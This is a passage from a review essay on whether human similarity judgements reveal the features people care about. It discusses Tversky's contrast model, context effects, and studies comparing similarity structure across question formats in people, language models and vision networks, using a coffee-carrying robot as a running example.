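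Goodman also showed that comparing items in pairs can hide which features the whole group shares. Suppose there are three disks, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Every pair shares a colour, but all three disks don't. If the disks were instead red and blue, red and yellow, and red and green, every pair would again share one colour, and a table of pairwise similarities could look the same. A researcher could tell the two sets apart by adding a plain red disk, which would resemble two disks in the first set and all three in the second. The features that similarity judgements can reveal therefore depend partly on which other items are included.

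### Tversky's contrast model

Amos Tversky, a psychologist, accepted that the importance of features varies and tried to work out how. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated each object as a set of features. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of objects $a$ and $b$, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

The first term covers the features that both objects have, the second those that only $a$ has, and the third those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how much a set of features stands out, and the weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task. Tversky called this the contrast model because it weighs shared features against distinctive ones. The model applies only after a person has picked a short list of relevant features from everything they know about the objects. The first premise is mostly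 about how people pick that list.

In the model, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ can differ from the similarity of $b$ to $a$. Tversky argued that when people judge how similar $a$ is to $b$, they focus on $a$, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Suppose the features that North Korea and China share have a total value of 8, those that only North Korea has total 2, and those that only China has total 6. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the similarity of North Korea to China is 8 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 5, but the similarity of China to North Korea is 8 − 4.5 − 0.5 = 3.

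Tversky tested this on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the same pairs in opposite directions, and the average rating was higher when the less prominent country came first (p < 0.01). A cosine is the same in both directions, so a model that relies on cosines can't reproduce this asymmetry. The problem is probably small for odd-one-out questions, which don't present one item as the standard for the others, but it matters more for formats that do. Tversky considered symmetry a useful approximation in many situations.

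People's choices also depend on whether they are asked about similarity or difference. When students chose which of two pairs of countries was more similar, 67% picked West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When others chose which pair was more *different*, 70% also picked the two Germanies. The contrast model can explain this if people give shared features more weight when they look for similarity. The students knew a lot about the Germanies, so that pair had more shared features and more distinguishing ones.

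Tversky also found evidence for the first premise. He had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, such as a bus, a sled and an elevator. Another 40 people had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its characteristic features. A measure built only from these lists, which gave more weight to features that more people mentioned, correlated with the ratings at 0.87. People's similarity judgements thus follow features that other people can name, at least for familiar objects. But characteristic features are not always the ones that matter for a purpose, since most people would mention that a boat floats even if they did not need to cross water.

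### How the other items change the answer

Tversky proposed that a feature gains weight when it helps people divide the items in front of them into groups. He asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria, changing one of the three between groups. In the 1970s, Poland and Hungary were communist, while Austria, Sweden and Norway were not.

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
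|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation is that people group the countries by political system when Poland is one of the options, so they match Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaces Poland, they group by geography and match Austria with Hungary. If this is right, changing a third option can reverse people's judgement about the other two, even if nobody chooses the third.

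A simpler explanation for much of the shift is that Norway may just take votes from Sweden, which it resembles, as Poland may from Hungary. If we add each newcomer's share to its neighbour's, the Nordic countries have 49% of the votes in the first group and 40% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance with 35 people in each group. Tversky found a larger change with drawings of faces, where the same sum gives the frowning faces 44% in one set and 20% in the other. But pooled results from later experiments that ruled out such vote-splitting showed no sign of a remaining effect. This particular effect is therefore weak support for the claim that context changes similarity.

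Tversky found a related effect with ratings instead of votes. He had students rate the similarity of neighbouring countries on a 20-point scale. Some saw only European pairs, some only American pairs, and some a mixture of the two. Average ratings were higher in the mixed lists (p < 0.05), although both countries in each pair came from the same continent. Being European doesn't distinguish any of the countries when all of them are European, so people seem to disregard it until an American pair appears. Similarly, if all the coffee robot's movements stayed well away from the laptop, the answers wouldn't reveal how much the owner cares about laptops.

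### The reply that comparing settles the respects

Similarity that can shift like this may seem too unstable to explain anything. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) agreed with Goodman that the central problem is to specify the respects in which things are similar, but argued that comparing the things helps to settle those respects.

They tested this with drawings that could be seen in two ways. One showed a comb-like shape with a stub at its right edge that could be a fourth prong or part of the base. Each of 24 students saw it beside a shape with either three or four clear prongs, and listed what the two drawings had in common and how they differed. Across 17 such sets, students' descriptions of the ambiguous drawing fitted the drawing beside it about 16 times per set, and the one not shown about five times. Students tended to match the drawing beside it even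 when listing differences. Beside the four-pronged shape, for example, they might say that one of the ambiguous drawing's prongs was warped, which assumes that the stub is a prong.

Medin and colleagues also disputed that similarity becomes superfluous once one names the respect in which two things are similar. Most similarity judgements combine many properties, and how people combine them needs its own explanation. Combining many properties also makes similarity useful. It is sensible to keep away from an unfamiliar snake that resembles a rattlesnake in many ways, because it may share other properties that one can't see, whereas a single shared property would be much weaker evidence of this.

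This is a good answer to the charge that similarity is arbitrary, but it supports the first premise less than it might seem. In the experiment with the drawings, the other drawing determined what people saw, and their own purposes played no part. Purposes can influence judgements if somebody mentions them. Medin and colleagues cite a study in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when asked to think of them as pets than when given no context. They also cite research on physics problems, which beginners sorted by surface details and experts by the principles needed to solve them. So an owner who has lived with a robot for a year may compare its movements differently from a crowd worker who has never seen one, even if the crowd worker would care about the same things after a year with the robot.

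### The coin and the pizza

A similarity judgement may also leave out something that a person would use in a real decision. In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips asked people about a round object 3 inches across. He chose that size because it was halfway between a quarter, an American coin about 1 inch wide, and the smallest pizza people could imagine, about 5 inches wide. Of the people asked what the object was, 63% chose a pizza, but 69% of those asked which it was more similar to chose the quarter.

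Both groups knew only the object's size, but they seem to have used it differently. The object is 2 inches wider than any quarter and 2 inches narrower than the smallest pizzas, but typical pizzas are much larger, so on average it is closer in size to the quarters. Classification, however, depends on how much the members of a category can vary. Suppose pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and quarters average 1 inch with a standard deviation of 0.01. The object is then 3 standard deviations from the average pizza and 200 from the average quarter, so it is much more likely to be a very small pizza than a quarter.

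Suppose the coffee robot moves the mug just outside the edge of the laptop in one movement and just inside it in another. The owner will probably call the movements very similar because they differ by a couple of centimetres, but would accept the first and forbid the second. The robot may therefore learn from similarity answers that distance from the laptop matters, but not where the limit lies. If it treats similar movements as equally acceptable, it could make the forbidden one.

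Later experiments reproduced Rips's result only under some conditions. When Smith and Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994, they found no difference between category and similarity judgements until they asked people to think aloud. Even then, 67% classified the object as a pizza, while those judging similarity split evenly. When the object was also described as silver, the difference disappeared, because about 75% of people chose the quarter in answer to both questions. In another of Rips's experiments, a chemical accident made a bird look like an insect, and people judged it more similar to an insect but still a bird. Estes and Hampton found this pattern only when the same people answered both questions, and only in a minority of them.

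Other evidence suggests that classification and similarity judgements do differ under some conditions. *The Differential Effects of Causes on Categorization and Similarity* examined whether this difference is limited to special cases, and found that knowing how an object's features cause one another affected classification much more than similarity. The split was even clearer when students learned to sort invented shapes into two categories by the arrangement of their legs, which was hard to notice but always gave the right answer. Each category also had its own large, striking upper part, but only some of the shapes had it. The students then saw new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the upper part of the other. Of 44 students, 30 consistently classified these shapes by the legs but judged similarity by the upper part.

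These students knew which feature mattered, since they had just used it to sort every shape correctly, but their similarity judgements followed a more noticeable one. The experimenters had deliberately made the legs inconspicuous, so the result shows that this can happen but not that it usually does. Similarity judgements are most likely to miss an important feature when it is hard to see, as the gap between a mug and a laptop may be when the camera looks down the length of the arm.

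Even if people's classifications differ from their similarity judgements, the two may not involve different mental processes. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, argue that one process can explain such differences if people classify a new item by its similarity to examples they remember. In Nosofsky's earlier work, the weights of the features in these comparisons change with the context. If that is right, a person's sense of similarity does guide their decisions, but possibly with different weights from those they use when a researcher asks which things are alike. Similarity judgements would then help a robot designer who wants to learn the features first and the weights later, but would be less helpful to anyone who wants to use the similarities as they stand.

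### Letting the weights depend on a context image

Born and colleagues built this idea into a model of how people compare photographs. For each of Roads and Love's grids, they used the central photograph as the context and combined the two photographs people had chosen with each of the six rejected ones. This gave six triplets per grid, each with the rejected photograph as the odd one out. They dropped any triplet in which two photographs came from the same category, because the answer would be too easy. This left about 1.25 million triplets.

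Write $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i$ for the embedding of photograph $i$ after a fitted linear transformation that is the same for every question, rescaled to length 1. The similarity of photographs $i$ and $j$ in the context of photograph $c$ is

$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{\top} A_c\, \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad A_c = B_c^{\top} B_c.$$

The network calculates the weight matrix $A_c$ separately for each context. A single linear layer turns the embedding of the context photograph into $B_c$, a matrix with only 16 or 32 rows, compared with the 768 numbers in each embedding. The model then puts the similarities into the softmax rule, as in the studies with fixed weights.

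The example of the dog, the canoe and the horse-drawn cart shows how this works with just two features. The first number stands for "animal" and the second for "vehicle", so the dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (0.6, 0.8). With equal weights, the cart is closer to the canoe. Suppose a deer as context doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle".

| Pair | Left over | Equal weights | With the deer |
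|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, canoe | Dog | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Cart, dog | Canoe | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Dog, canoe | Cart | 0 | 0 |

The odd one out changes from the dog to the canoe, which is also the answer people give when the deer is in view. The photographs still have the same features.

Born and colleagues tested six networks, three in their original form and three that earlier researchers had retrained to match human similarity judgements. Letting the weights vary improved accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points over a fixed transformation. The "up to 15%" in the paper's summary is a relative gain, such as the rise from 59.5% to 68.5% for the retrained SigLIP. The original networks gained up to 17% on the same measure. A further fixed transformation improved the retrained networks by only one to two points, whereas variable weights added about nine, so one set of weights evidently can't account for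 all of people's answers to these grids.

But the model can also get the right answer just by leaving out the photograph least like the context, and the formula shows how. If $B_c$ is simply the context's own embedding $\mathbf{c}$, written as a row, the similarity becomes

$$s_{ij|c} = (\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i \cdot \mathbf{c})(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j \cdot \mathbf{c}),$$

which is largest for the two photographs that most resemble the context, as long as the resemblances are positive. With the deer at (1, 0), the dog and the cart get 0.6 and the other two pairs get 0, so the canoe is again the odd one out. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the deer changed how people saw the other photographs. Born and colleagues acknowledge that people never had to judge whether the two chosen photographs were similar to each other.

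They also mention that their model can give more weight to any direction in the embedding, including mixtures that correspond to nothing in particular, whereas people seem to shift their attention between certain fixed dimensions. They suggest that future models should include the person's goals and the questions that came before. Goals are the context that matters most for the first premise. A photograph of a deer can briefly make animals relevant, but the owner cares about the laptop because a full mug of coffee is being delivered beside it.

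### Three ways to deal with context

Telling people which respect to compare things in removes most of the ambiguity that worried Goodman, but it gives them part of the answer and reveals nothing about the features left out. As a compromise, researchers can name a purpose, as in the study of pets, and let people supply the features. They might ask which two movements are most alike as ways of carrying a full mug. But naming a purpose makes the question more like one about preference. An owner might pair a movement that passes over the laptop with one that tilts the mug, because both end in a spill, and a robot would then learn that two quite different features are the same. Sometimes a more general instruction is enough. When Ahn and Dennis (2001) told people to consider all the information available, their similarity judgements no longer differed from their classifications.

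Another is to average over many contexts, as the THINGS studies do by varying the third object. No single comparison then has much influence, and the researcher doesn't have to name any feature. But the average gives each feature a weight that depends on how often it separates the items in the collection. Suppose that one movement in a hundred passes close to the laptop. The chance that a random triplet contains at least one such movement is

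$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 3\%.$$

An embedding that ignored the laptop could still get the other 97% of questions right, even if the laptop were the owner's main concern. A researcher could solve this by including more movements near the laptop, but only if they already suspected that laptops matter. Averaging also discards the changes in feature weights that Born and colleagues tried to model. When the answers come from many people, it mixes differences between people with differences between contexts.

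The third remedy is to vary one feature at a time. A researcher could show a movement with two altered versions, one with the mug higher and one with it nearer the laptop. If the person leaves out the version nearer the laptop, that change made more difference to them than the change in height. This would also help people like the *SIRL* participants who struggled to trade one feature off against another. The method needs few movements. Five features with three possible values each give 243 combinations, but one starting movement and ten altered versions cover every change to a single feature of that movement.

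This method provides no evidence about how features act in combination. Eleven movements are enough only if each feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others, and a mug's height may matter much more above a laptop than above an empty table. Many features also can't be changed separately in photographs of real things, since a horse-drawn cart without the horse is a different object. The researcher also has to start from a list of features again.

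People also notice a single change because nothing else differs. If two movements differ only in the angle of the elbow, the owner will notice the elbow and may well call the movements different, even if the owner doesn't care about elbows. To find out whether the owner cares, the researcher would have to ask a different question, such as whether the change would affect which movement the owner wants the robot to make.

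## Do different similarity questions give the same picture?

The second premise is that people's answers stay the same when the researcher asks the question differently. If the owner of the coffee robot groups movements by height when picking the odd one out, but by distance from the laptop when rating pairs, an engineer has two maps of the same movements. The engineer needs a further argument for calling either one the owner's representation.

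Some differences between two maps are harmless. People make mistakes, so the maps would differ a little even if the owner answered the same questions twice. Two formats may also draw on the same features but weight them differently, which may not matter to an engineer who plans to learn the weights later. The difference is more serious if a feature shows up in one format but not in another. Agreement between formats makes it less likely that a map is a by-product of one way of asking, but it doesn't prove that the map is right, since both formats could share a fault, such as a camera angle that hides the gap between the mug and the laptop.

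We shouldn't expect people's answers to different similarity questions to agree perfectly. Tversky found that students picked the same pair of countries whether he asked for the more similar pair or the more different one. The important questions are how large the differences are and whether they are larger for machines.

### People's answers about tools and reptiles

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of asking about the same 30 things. Half were tools, such as a hammer and a vacuum cleaner, and half were reptiles or amphibians, such as a cobra and a toad.

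| Task | Who answered | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 1,003 Dutch speakers in Belgium, early 2000s | listed about 10 features per word; four raters then checked every feature against every object |
| Triplets | 18 online workers in the US, 2022 | chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, 3,600 times in all |
| Pair ratings | 10 online workers in the US, 2023 | each rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7 |

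The Belgian lists came from an older and larger study of 295 objects. Suresh and colleagues counted two objects as close if they shared many of the listed features. They then made one map of the 30 objects for each task and compared the maps by Procrustes analysis. This method rotates, shifts and resizes one map until it fits another as closely as possible. The square of the resulting correlation is the share of variation in one map that the other accounts for.

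The feature lists shared 96% of their variation with the triplets and 84% with the ratings, while the triplets and the ratings shared 72%. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people's concepts stay very similar across tasks, languages and cultures.

The choice of items makes this conclusion easier to reach. A cobra differs so much from a hammer that almost any sensible question will separate the two groups, and people's maps showed this division far more strongly than any differences among the reptiles or among the tools. Suppose the division accounts for 90% of the spread in each of two maps, and the positions within each group are completely unrelated. The Procrustes correlation would still be at least 0.9, and its square at least

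$$0.9^2 = 0.81.$$

The figure could therefore be 84% even if the questions gave quite different results for which reptiles are alike. An engineer would face the same problem with a set of movements in which half the mugs stayed upright and half tipped over. Every question would separate the spills from the rest, so agreement between the questions would be weak evidence that they give similar results for height or the laptop.

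The two maps that agreed least, one from triplets and one from ratings, both came from American online workers answering in English about a year apart. The two that agreed best came from different continents, languages and decades. So the choice of question seems to have affected these maps more than language or culture did, although two of the groups were small, with 18 and 10 people.

### GPT-3 and FLAN

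Suresh and colleagues then gave the same tasks to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. For the feature lists, they asked it five times for the features of each object, which produced 580 different features. They then asked it whether each object had each feature, for instance whether alligators are ectothermic. GPT-3's lists had contained only 786 of the 17,400 combinations of object and feature, but it answered yes to 7,845. The table shows how much of the variation in people's maps each of GPT-3's maps accounted for.

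| GPT-3's task | People's feature lists | People's triplets | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists, after checking | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pair ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3 would have seemed very human-like in a study using only feature lists, but rather unlike people in one using only ratings. Its ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in its other two maps. Results for FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, depended on the question too, and its ratings did not reliably separate even tools from reptiles.

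Suresh and colleagues attribute the contrast to how people and models store meaning. On their account, people have a core of conceptual knowledge that stays much the same from task to task. A language model computes its representation of each word from the surrounding text, so a change of instructions can change the representation. They conclude that such a model may have no coherent core.

Another possible, narrower explanation is that GPT-3 was just bad at expressing similarity as a number from 1 to 7. Most of the incoherence came from its ratings, while its feature lists and triplets shared 72% of their variation, as much as people's triplets and ratings did. GPT-3's checked feature lists also matched people's ratings better (89%) than people's own triplets did (72%), which is hard to explain if it had no human-like structure to draw on.

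Some of the FLAN models' answers look like failures at the task. Asked whether an alligator or a spanner is closer in meaning to a shovel, both FLAN models in the study chose the alligator. One of them, given a caiman and a crocodile, answered "Dangerous". When models wrote out their reasoning first, their maps became more like people's, but only some models became more consistent across tasks, and none came close to people's consistency.

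### What later language models have changed

Later studies tested far more models on far more objects, but usually with only one kind of question. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models on 128 objects from THINGS. Each model made about 35,000 judgements about which of two objects was more like a third. The researchers fitted a 30-dimensional embedding to each model's judgements and used Procrustes analysis to compare it with the embedding fitted to people's THINGS answers.

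The best model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, accounted for 49% of the variation in the human embedding, and the worst accounted for 2.5%. GPT-5.4, a commercial model, scored below some open models that do considerably worse on standard tests of ability. FastText, an old and very small system that gives each word one fixed embedding, did surprisingly well.

The best predictor of a high score was instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests. It raised the score of the largest Gemma 3 model from 14% to 46%, and that of the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters from 10% to 46%. Studdiford and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the objects with 213 words for emotions. They interpret the higher scores as a change in the models' representations, but the scores could also be higher because tuned models are better at answering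 the question.

The models and the people also answered different questions. The models read the names of objects and compared two of them with a third, while the people saw photographs and picked the odd one out. Studdiford and colleagues argue that both procedures give comparable structures, because two methods of fitting an embedding to human answers about 77 concepts gave almost identical results (99% shared variation). That check rules out the fitting method as a source of error, but both methods used the same answers, so it doesn't show what would happen if people answered a different question. Part of the gap between 49% and a perfect score may come from the photographs or the wording.

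The formula used to compare the maps, however, made hardly any difference. Scores from RSA and from a third common measure correlated with the Procrustes scores at 0.97 and 0.99. So a reader of such a study has more reason to worry about which question the models answered than about the formula.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, followed the human experiment more closely. They gave the odd-one-out questions from THINGS to GPT-3.5 using descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 using pictures. They collected 4.7 million answers from each model and derived 66 dimensions from them, as others had done for people.

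People and both models shared many dimensions, including several for animals, food and technology. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red and black, and for shapes such as tubes and spheres. The models had extra dimensions for categories such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. The models' maps broadly resembled people's, but the models relied more on finer categories and less on appearance.

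None of this repeats the original test of asking one model in several ways, but *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) comes closer. It had models rate emotional situations on 17 dimensions, and the ratings show indirectly which dimensions distinguish one emotion from another. The researchers then asked the models directly how important each dimension is for telling two emotions apart. The direct and indirect answers agreed moderately to strongly, most strongly for Google's Gemini models, followed by other advanced models. This suggests that newer models are more consistent than GPT-3 was, although the questions were about what separates two emotions, not how alike they are.

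### Asking a model and reading its embeddings

Researchers can ask a language model which word is closer, or they can calculate the answer from the cosines of its embeddings. They don't have the second option with people. Studdiford and colleagues chose to ask, because people take the test that way and because nobody has a general rule for which part of a model to take embeddings from. Older language systems produced only embeddings, so researchers had to use those.

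*Cat, Rat, Meow* used the same word triplets to examine a model's internal representations and to ask it for similarity judgements. At every layer, the researchers calculated which of two words had the larger cosine with the reference word, and they reported the layer that agreed best with the human majority. To ask the model, they adapted the instructions that people had received. Guessing would match the majority 50% of the time, and the average person matched it 82% of the time.

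| Instruction-tuned model | Parameters | Reading | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 81% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 82% | 82% |

When asked, the smallest models did no better than guessing, yet their embeddings matched the majority almost as well as an average person does. Formatting errors don't explain the poor answers, since at most 4% of them were invalid. Model size made a large difference to the answers but little difference to the embedding results. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores gives the embeddings a small advantage, but one far smaller than 36 points.

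This also casts some doubt on the benefit of instruction tuning that Studdiford and colleagues found. When they asked the tuned and untuned versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the tuned one accounted for 44% of the variation in the human embedding and the untuned one for 18%. But tuning raised the model's reading score only from 77% to 82%. Although the two scales are not comparable, tuning seems to have mostly taught this model to answer. The reading score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 66% to 79%, so tuning probably changed that model's embeddings as well.

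Reading and asking can give a large model equal scores but different answers on many triplets. If the model matches the majority on 79% of triplets by each method, the 21% it gets wrong could be different triplets each time. The two methods would then disagree on 42% of the triplets and agree on 58%.

Du and colleagues made two tables of similarities for 48 objects, one from a model's odd-one-out choices and one from its embeddings. They measured agreement by correlating the two tables with each other and with people's similarities.

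| Model | Asking and reading | Asking and people | Reading and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (text) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL (text and images) | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% shared variation, and one of 0.38 to about 14%. Qwen2-VL's answers resembled people's answers more than they resembled its own embeddings. Which model looks more human-like also depends on the method. Llama 3.1 is slightly ahead when researchers compare embeddings, but Qwen2-VL is far ahead when they ask the models directly.

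One reason for the gap is that a model answering a question doesn't have to compare the embeddings that a researcher reads. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, point out that language models work on one fragment of text at a time and may not draw on such representations when they write. A model that reasons in writing can also work out an answer over many steps. *Cat, Rat, Meow* suggests that a model's score from its embeddings might set a rough upper limit on its score when asked, but a small model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is a clear exception. It scored 80% when asked, while no layer's embeddings scored above 71%.

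How a request is written can also distort the answers. In the word triplets, people's favourite option happened to come first 70% of the time, so a model that always chose the first option would score 70% without comparing anything. The researchers therefore randomised the order, which had a large effect only on the smaller Qwen models. Most models produced hardly any valid answers when given only the short question that people had answered.

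Similarities read from a model's embeddings also depend on context, since the embedding of a word changes with the text around it. Xu and colleagues avoided ambiguous words such as "bat" by giving Llama 3 70B a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asking for the word. They put solved examples before the description, then recorded the model's representation of the thing described. After one example, the table of similarities between objects correlated at 0.80 with the table after 120 examples, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. With enough examples, then, the model's similarity structure settled and no longer depended on which examples preceded the description.

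This qualifies the claim that language models lack a stable core but doesn't refute it, because Suresh and colleagues changed the task, while Xu and colleagues kept the task and changed the examples.

How well a fixed set of embeddings matches people depends on which human judgements it is compared with. The representations from Llama 3 correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText. On the odd-one-out questions from THINGS, they matched people's choices 52.4% of the time, a little more than halfway from chance to the ceiling. Their worst errors were on triplets where people had chosen by colour or texture. The pair ratings were based on words and the odd-one-out choices on photographs, so people were not judging by the same features in the two tests.

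The better method depends on how people will use the machine. Reading similarity from the embeddings suits an image search that ranks pictures by them, while asking the machine to judge similarity suits a chatbot.

### One alignment score among several for vision models

For vision networks, the same problem is whether a network that scores well on one test of human-likeness also scores well on others. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, examined 86 networks, most for images and some for text. They had people learn a rule from examples instead of asking them what was alike.

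In one task, 91 people gave each of 120 pictured objects to one of two dinosaurs and learned whether that dinosaur liked the gift. The rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was, and nobody told participants which of these properties mattered. In the other task, 82 people chose between two pictures 60 times and saw how many points each was worth. No picture appeared twice, so people could succeed only by generalising from earlier pictures, and most did so within a few trials.

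Demircan and colleagues then trained a simple linear model on each network's embeddings of the same pictures in the same order. Before each trial, the model had seen only what the participant had seen. They measured how well its predictions explained the participant's choices by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{random}}},$$

where $L$ is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when a model gives a low probability to what people chose. Guessing between two options costs 0.69 per choice, so a model with a cost of 0.52 would have an $R^2$ of 0.25. Networks trained on images with captions took the top seven places in the dinosaur task and the top six in the other.

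Demircan and colleagues compared this ranking of the networks with the rankings from earlier tests of alignment.

| Earlier test | Correlation with alignment on the learning tasks |
|---|---|
| THINGS odd-one-out, with a linear probe | 0.61 |
| THINGS odd-one-out, embeddings unchanged | 0.54 |
| A separate set of similarity judgements | 0.35 |
| A fine-grained choice between two images | none |
| Overlap with the image regions that people use | −0.48 |

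The two highest correlations partly reflect shared material. The learning tasks used THINGS pictures, and the properties that defined the rules came from an embedding fitted to the odd-one-out answers. Given this overlap, a correlation of 0.61 is modest, since it leaves over 60% of the variation in the networks' ranks unexplained. The correlation of 0.35 is probably a better guide to how well odd-one-out scores would predict results on a task built from different material.

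The negative correlation means that networks that learned more like people tended to rely on different parts of the image than people do. Demircan and colleagues suggest that matching people pixel by pixel may conflict with matching their sense of what a whole picture is about. But many of the 86 networks are variants of the same few designs, so they are not independent cases. A single family of networks that learned like people but relied on different regions could produce much of the correlation.

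A single alignment score therefore describes the result for one question, one set of items and one way of getting the machine's answer. A buyer who chose a network for its high THINGS score could reasonably hope it would also group new everyday objects by broad kind. The buyer could not infer from the score that the network would match people on fine differences between similar images, and it might well rely on parts of the picture that people ignore. For the coffee robot, those fine differences could matter most, as they do at the edge of the laptop.

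Conclusions about how to build human-like networks also depend on the test. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that larger networks were no better at matching people's odd-one-out answers. On the learning tasks, larger networks did match people better, with a correlation of 0.48. Demircan and colleagues suspect this is because learning a rule is more demanding than comparing three pictures.

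They also tested networks that other researchers had retrained to be more human-like. One method trained networks to use the same image regions as people, another trained them on human comparisons of synthetic images, and a third trained them on the THINGS odd-one-out answers. None consistently made networks better at predicting how people learn, and the one based on synthetic images made them worse. Improving a network's score on one kind of human judgement can therefore leave its score on another unchanged, or lower it.

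## Does a matching score show matching features?

The third premise, that a machine that reproduces people's similarity answers uses the same features as they do, can fail. Suppose there are four pictures, showing a brown horse, a brown dog, a grey hammer and a grey spanner. A person sorts them into animals and tools, and a machine sorts them by colour. Every triplet contains two pictures from one group and one from the other, so the person and the machine always choose the same odd one out, and the machine scores 100% without representing animals or tools.

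Colour and kind are confounded here because they always vary together, so more answers to the same questions wouldn't separate them. A linear probe wouldn't either, because if the machine represented both features, the probe could fit the answers perfectly using either one. The researcher has to add a picture that breaks the link, such as a brown wooden mallet, which creates six new triplets.

| New triplet | Person leaves out | Machine leaves out |
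|---|---|---|
| Mallet, an animal, a grey tool (four triplets) | the animal | the grey tool |
| Mallet, horse, dog | the mallet | no preference |
| Mallet, hammer, spanner | no preference | the mallet |

If the person and the machine guess whenever they have no preference, the expected score over all ten triplets falls to

$$\frac{4 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{10} \approx 47\%.$$

One picture has such a large effect only because the set is tiny. In a collection of 50 brown animals, 49 grey tools and the mallet, the person and the machine give opposite answers to just 2,450 of the 161,700 triplets, or 1.5%. A study that picked triplets at random would hardly detect the difference, especially if people disagreed with each other as often as they do about the THINGS photographs. A researcher who already suspected that colour explained the difference could choose triplets that include the mallet.

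Many features vary together in real images. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) points out that faces that differ more in overall shape or expression also tend to differ more in colour and surface texture. A network that compares only skin texture may therefore rank pairs of faces by similarity in much the same order as one that compares their shapes.

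### Testing the method on simulated answers

Nobody knows for certain which features people use, so a study of people can't show whether its best-scoring network is the right one. In a check called model recovery, researchers instead simulate the answers with a known network and see whether that network scores best. Itamar Avitan and Tal Golan did this on a large scale in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using 20 vision networks with varied designs and training.

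1. They fitted a linear transformation of each network's embeddings to about 4.5 million human answers from THINGS, so that each network imitated people as closely as it could.
2. They adjusted the randomness of each network's choices until its answers varied as much as people's do.
3. They chose one network as the source and used it to generate answers to new triplets, one answer for each.
4. They returned to the original embeddings of all 20 networks, including the source, and fitted each one to the simulated answers from scratch.
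5. They tested the 20 fitted networks on images left out of the fitting and recorded which network predicted the answers best.

A reliable method would pick the source every time. Avitan and Golan used each network as the source 30 times, which gave 600 simulated studies for each of 18 amounts of data. Random guessing would pick the correct source in 5% of the studies.

With a few thousand training triplets, the source ranked first less than 20% of the time. With about 100,000, which Avitan and Golan call typical of a small experiment, it ranked first less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it ranked first less than 80% of the time, and the rate had levelled off. The 2022 comparison of vision models fitted each of its probes to roughly 433,000 triplets, which falls between the last two amounts.

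The errors also favoured particular networks. A version of CLIP built on the ResNet-50 architecture often won when another network had produced the answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a network always wins when it is the source and also wins 5% of the time when any of the other 19 is. If all 20 were equally likely to be the source beforehand, a win by this network would leave the probability that it is the source at only

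$$\frac{1}{1 + 19 \times 0.05} \approx 51\%.$$

This matters for the human data because the same version of CLIP had the highest score there after fitting.

| Network | Unchanged | Each number rescaled | Full transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| Vision transformer trained to classify | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| SimCLR | 38.8% | 51.0% | 56.9% |
| DINOv2 | 41.3% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
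| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |
| Average of all 20 | 43.2% | 49.4% | 55.5% |

Fitting raised every score but also brought the scores closer together. The gap between the best and worst networks shrank from 17 points to 9, and 13 of the 20 ended up between 55% and 58%. CLIP learned from images with captions and the vision transformer from category labels, yet their scores differ by only 0.3 points.

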